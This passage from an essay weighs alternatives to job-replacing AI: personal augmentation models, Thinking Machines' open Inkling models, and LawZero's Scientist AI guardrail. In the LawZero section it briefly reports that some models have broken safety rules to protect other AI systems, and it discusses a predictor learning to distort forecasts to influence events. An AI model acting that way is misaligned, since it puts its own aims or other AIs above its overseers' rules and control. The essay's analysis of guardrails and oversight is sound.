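*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) offers a more technical version of the same proposal. The model would try to emulate its user's values and preferences to amplify that person, not replace them. It would keep adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as it read what the user wrote. It would also use active learning, asking the questions whose answers would teach it most.

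Drago also wants to decentralise AI, so that a handful of companies do not own all the strong models and the computers that run them. That would take methods for training one model across many sites, hardware that people can run themselves, open models, and new ways for small businesses to raise money. Finally, he wants narrow tools that are superhuman in one field, like AlphaFold, though a frontier lab built that one. Narrow tools are the safest part of his programme, because a protein model can't do an accountant's job or seize control of anything.

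Personal models pose a problem that Drago doesn't resolve. A model that has learned everything an accountant knows about her clients is the best starting point for replacing her. She may earn money from the model if she owns it, but if her employer owns it, he may no longer need her. Employers generally own what their staff produce at work, so her future would depend on contracts and employment law as much as on the software.

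### Thinking Machines

A much larger company, Thinking Machines, has adopted some of the same ideas. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded it in February 2025. It raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that the company grew from about 30 employees to about 120 in the year to March 2026, when it made a large computing deal with Nvidia. By then it had lost one co-founder to Meta and two to OpenAI, though a source close to the company said it had hired more people from the top labs than it had lost to rivals.

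Thinking Machines' mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, cites Drago and his co-author Rudolf Laine. It argues that most AI comes from a few places and then stops learning, while useful knowledge is scattered among the people who do the work. A shopkeeper rearranging her shelves knows things about her customers that she couldn't write down, and that knowledge keeps changing. The company therefore wants customers to retrain models themselves. It thinks instructions in a prompt change only a model's surface habits, so a user's values need to be in the weights.

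In July 2026 Thinking Machines released a model with weights that anyone can download. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes it as a good base for customising, but not the strongest model available. In November the company released Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. The strongest public models score about twice that.

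This gives users more control, but not full independence. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so even at half a byte each, it needs about 490 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Most small businesses would have to rent computers from a cloud company to run it.

An alternative can also add to the technology it opposes. The Tribune reports that Thinking Machines trained its new model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and that the model is better at working on its own for extended periods. The company says that machines should do what they can do reliably and know when to ask for help. That is reasonable, and customers want good agents, but a firm can use an open model to replace its programmers as easily as to help them. OpenAI and Anthropic also began as alternatives and then joined the race, so Thinking Machines might not keep making products that need people.

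### Whether automation wins anyway

Barnett and colleagues think that all such companies will lose in the end, though they accept that AI will help workers for a while because its abilities are still limited. They compare a cleaner who has a vacuum or a robotic arm with a robot that cleans rooms by itself. The cleaner has to be in the room, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once with no cleaners.

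Drago replies that augmentation could follow a learning curve like solar power's. There are more individuals who want help than companies that want to automate, and large companies adopt products slowly, so the makers of personal tools would get more feedback and improve faster. He thinks building these tools has to start now, because if ordinary people lose their incomes to automation first, the market for tools that help them will shrink.

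The comparison with solar power is weak here. Solar panels got cheaper while coal power hardly did. If a product starts at twice its rival's price and gets 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of output, it can catch up after about three doublings, but only if the rival's price stays the same. Augmentation and automation mostly use the same models and chips, so when those improve, both get cheaper.

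An employer cares whether the person adds more than she costs. Suppose that an AI system alone does a job worth $100, that a person using it does a job worth $130, and that her time costs $20. Running the AI costs $1 either way. The employer gains $109 with her and $99 without her, so he keeps her. If the AI improves until its work is worth $125 alone and $135 with her, he gains $114 with her and $124 without her, so he lets her go. Making the AI cheaper wouldn't save her job, because it would lower his costs by the same amount with or without her.

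For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a good player with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the player added nothing. Thinking Machines concedes that AI needs no human help in chess or in much of mathematics, but argues that these are special cases, because the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden. A restaurant's goals change from week to week, and much of what matters isn't written down. This argument is the best reply to Mechanize and is probably right about many jobs for now. But an AI system that works in a restaurant for a year could learn a good deal of what the staff know, especially if the restaurant pays to train it.

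The evidence from human–AI teams is mixed. On average, they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a reanalysis that found this conclusion too pessimistic. Ethan Mollick, who wrote a bestseller about working alongside chatbots, thinks coding agents have already made the book's picture of work outdated. His One Useful Thing essay, *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, cites Anthropic's report that AI writes 80 per cent of the company's code and that each developer ships eight times as much. Those developers still have jobs, so this is augmentation of a kind, but the company will need fewer of them unless it wants eight times as much software.

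*Steering AI Beyond Automation*, by the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that engineers have barely tried the alternative. It says computer science favours automation partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the field's own culture. Good collaboration between people and AI poses different technical problems, which most researchers ignore or don't recognise as problems. If the paper is right, better tools could raise the amount a person adds to the AI, from $10 to $30 in the example. It also means that few people are doing this work, so one more engineer should matter most here.

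Governments could change the result too, as they did with solar power. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and software and equipment at about 5 per cent. If the rates were equal, employers would keep some workers they now have a tax reason to replace.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, is trying to build an alternative to AI assistants and agents. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the launch funding at $40 million, about the same sum in Canadian dollars.

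LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. Today's models begin by learning to imitate human writing. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that they may pick up human drives this way, which could explain why some have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. LawZero would instead label its training text so that the model can distinguish facts from people's claims. If a page says the earth is flat, the model should learn only that a person wrote that.

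The training would also ignore the effects of the model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts a bank run, customers hear of it and withdraw their money, and the training rewards the model for being right. The model might learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. LawZero wants to remove that incentive, so that the model has no reason to distort an answer to influence events.

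*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out the mathematical case, including a limit on the risk of harm under certain assumptions. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls this a new mathematical framework. Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026) reports that Bengio's research had already made him more optimistic by “a big margin.” Still, a proof protects people only if engineers can build a large system that satisfies its assumptions, and LawZero has not yet shown that they can.

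Its first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' models. If an AI agent proposed to install a software update, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the surrounding software would block the update if that chance was above a set threshold. The threshold has to be very low when agents take many actions. If agents took a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious harm on any given day. *AI Safety* treats the guardrail as one protection among several and recommends independent checks on the rest of the system.

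*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff, hoped to have 100 within a year and still hadn't decided what it would sell. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, said the team would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product. It would therefore be a mistake to judge LawZero by its market share.

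In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero (2026) said it would use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing in Canada. Ministers from both countries praised it for strengthening their control over AI as well as for its safety. Governments that don't want to depend on American labs may be an important source of money for alternatives. But LawZero had said it chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Protecting itself will be harder now that two governments are paying for most of its work.

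LawZero's funding is roughly 220 million US dollars, a very large sum for a safety nonprofit. Anthropic raised about 300 times as much in a single round in May. That round was also more than 30 times what Thinking Machines raised in July 2025. LawZero can't expect to outspend the labs on a general model, so a guardrail that works with their models is a sensible first aim.

### Dangers from systems that other people build

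An alternative doesn't protect its builders from a dangerous system that somebody else builds. Suppose that each of four labs has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 per cent

If a fifth lab opens and is perfectly safe, the chance is still 3.9 per cent. It falls to about 3.0 per cent only if the safe lab drives one of the others out of business or persuades it to stop.

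LawZero's guardrail could do better than a fifth lab, because the other labs could use it. If it halved the danger at each lab and all four adopted it, the yearly risk would fall to about 2.0 per cent. If one lab refused, the risk would be about 2.5 per cent, and that lab would account for about 40 per cent of it. The lab that refuses is likely to be the least careful, so its starting risk may be much higher than 1 per cent. A law requiring every lab to use a good guardrail would do much more than voluntary sales, and such a law is easier to pass once the guardrail exists.

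The guardrail might also speed up what Bengio fears. Companies hesitate to give AI agents important work partly because they don't trust them. Patriquin cites a RAND report that found investment in AI safety and trust could pay for itself by encouraging more companies to adopt the technology. A product that made agents trustworthy could therefore bring more money to the labs that build them, much as RLHF did. If companies would use the agents anyway, this drawback is small compared with the harm the guardrail prevents. But if distrust is the main obstacle, LawZero should worry about speeding adoption, particularly while its checks work only on familiar kinds of danger.

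LawZero may also finish too late. Frontier labs already use their own agents to develop new models, while LawZero is still hiring and arranging its computing. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up good ones, and here both matter equally. A six-month pause by the frontier labs would be worth much more if LawZero used those months to finish a working guardrail. LawZero's engineers would benefit from a pause too, but they can do little to bring one about by writing code.

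### Which futures an alternative can prevent

Building alternatives is most promising for people who mainly fear losing their work. It doesn't have to succeed everywhere to help them. If a hospital buys its radiologists better tools and keeps employing them, those jobs survive even if another hospital automates. In work that depends on trust or on unwritten knowledge, good products alone might keep people employed for years.

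They probably can't do so forever. Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Matthew Barnett, now of Mechanize, that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. The founders of Mechanize expect governments, investments and charity to support people if that happens. Drago doubts it, because countries that rely on oil revenue often neglect citizens whose labour they don't need. Either way, software alone can't determine who receives the income from machines that need no workers. That takes laws about ownership and tax, which people will find easier to win while employers still need their labour.

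People who fear that a few companies or governments will hold too much power need independent models to choose from, but building them is not enough. The owner of the data centre can still raise the rent, and a dominant company can buy a small rival or cut off its access. Developers of personal models and open weights also need competition law and some guarantee of access to computing. Stallman relied only on copyright law to keep software free, which worked very well until companies began to keep their software on their own servers.

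This remedy conflicts with the remedy for extinction. If many people can download and change a powerful model, no single company can control it, but no one can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Thinking Machines acknowledges this problem, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that the useful and harmful sides of technology can't be separated. It planned to publish the weights of Inkling 2 Small only after outside testers had finished testing it. That is sensible for a model well behind the frontier, but it wouldn't be for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer who fears both concentrated power and extinction has to decide which risk she would rather increase.

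An alternative can't prevent extinction by itself, but it can make restraint easier. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The restrictions gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes, which helped governments go on to ban CFCs almost completely. If Scientist AI could do much of the medical research that people want from autonomous systems, governments would give up less by restricting those systems.

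Scientists can both build AI and oppose its harmful uses. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) worry that researchers who see only AI's harms will treat it as a lost cause and leave its development to others. They ask scientists to build good uses of AI, expose harmful ones, reform the industry, and prepare universities and democratic institutions for AI's effects. One person can't do all of that well. An engineer who is good at building might reasonably join LawZero and leave the campaigning to others, provided someone is doing it.
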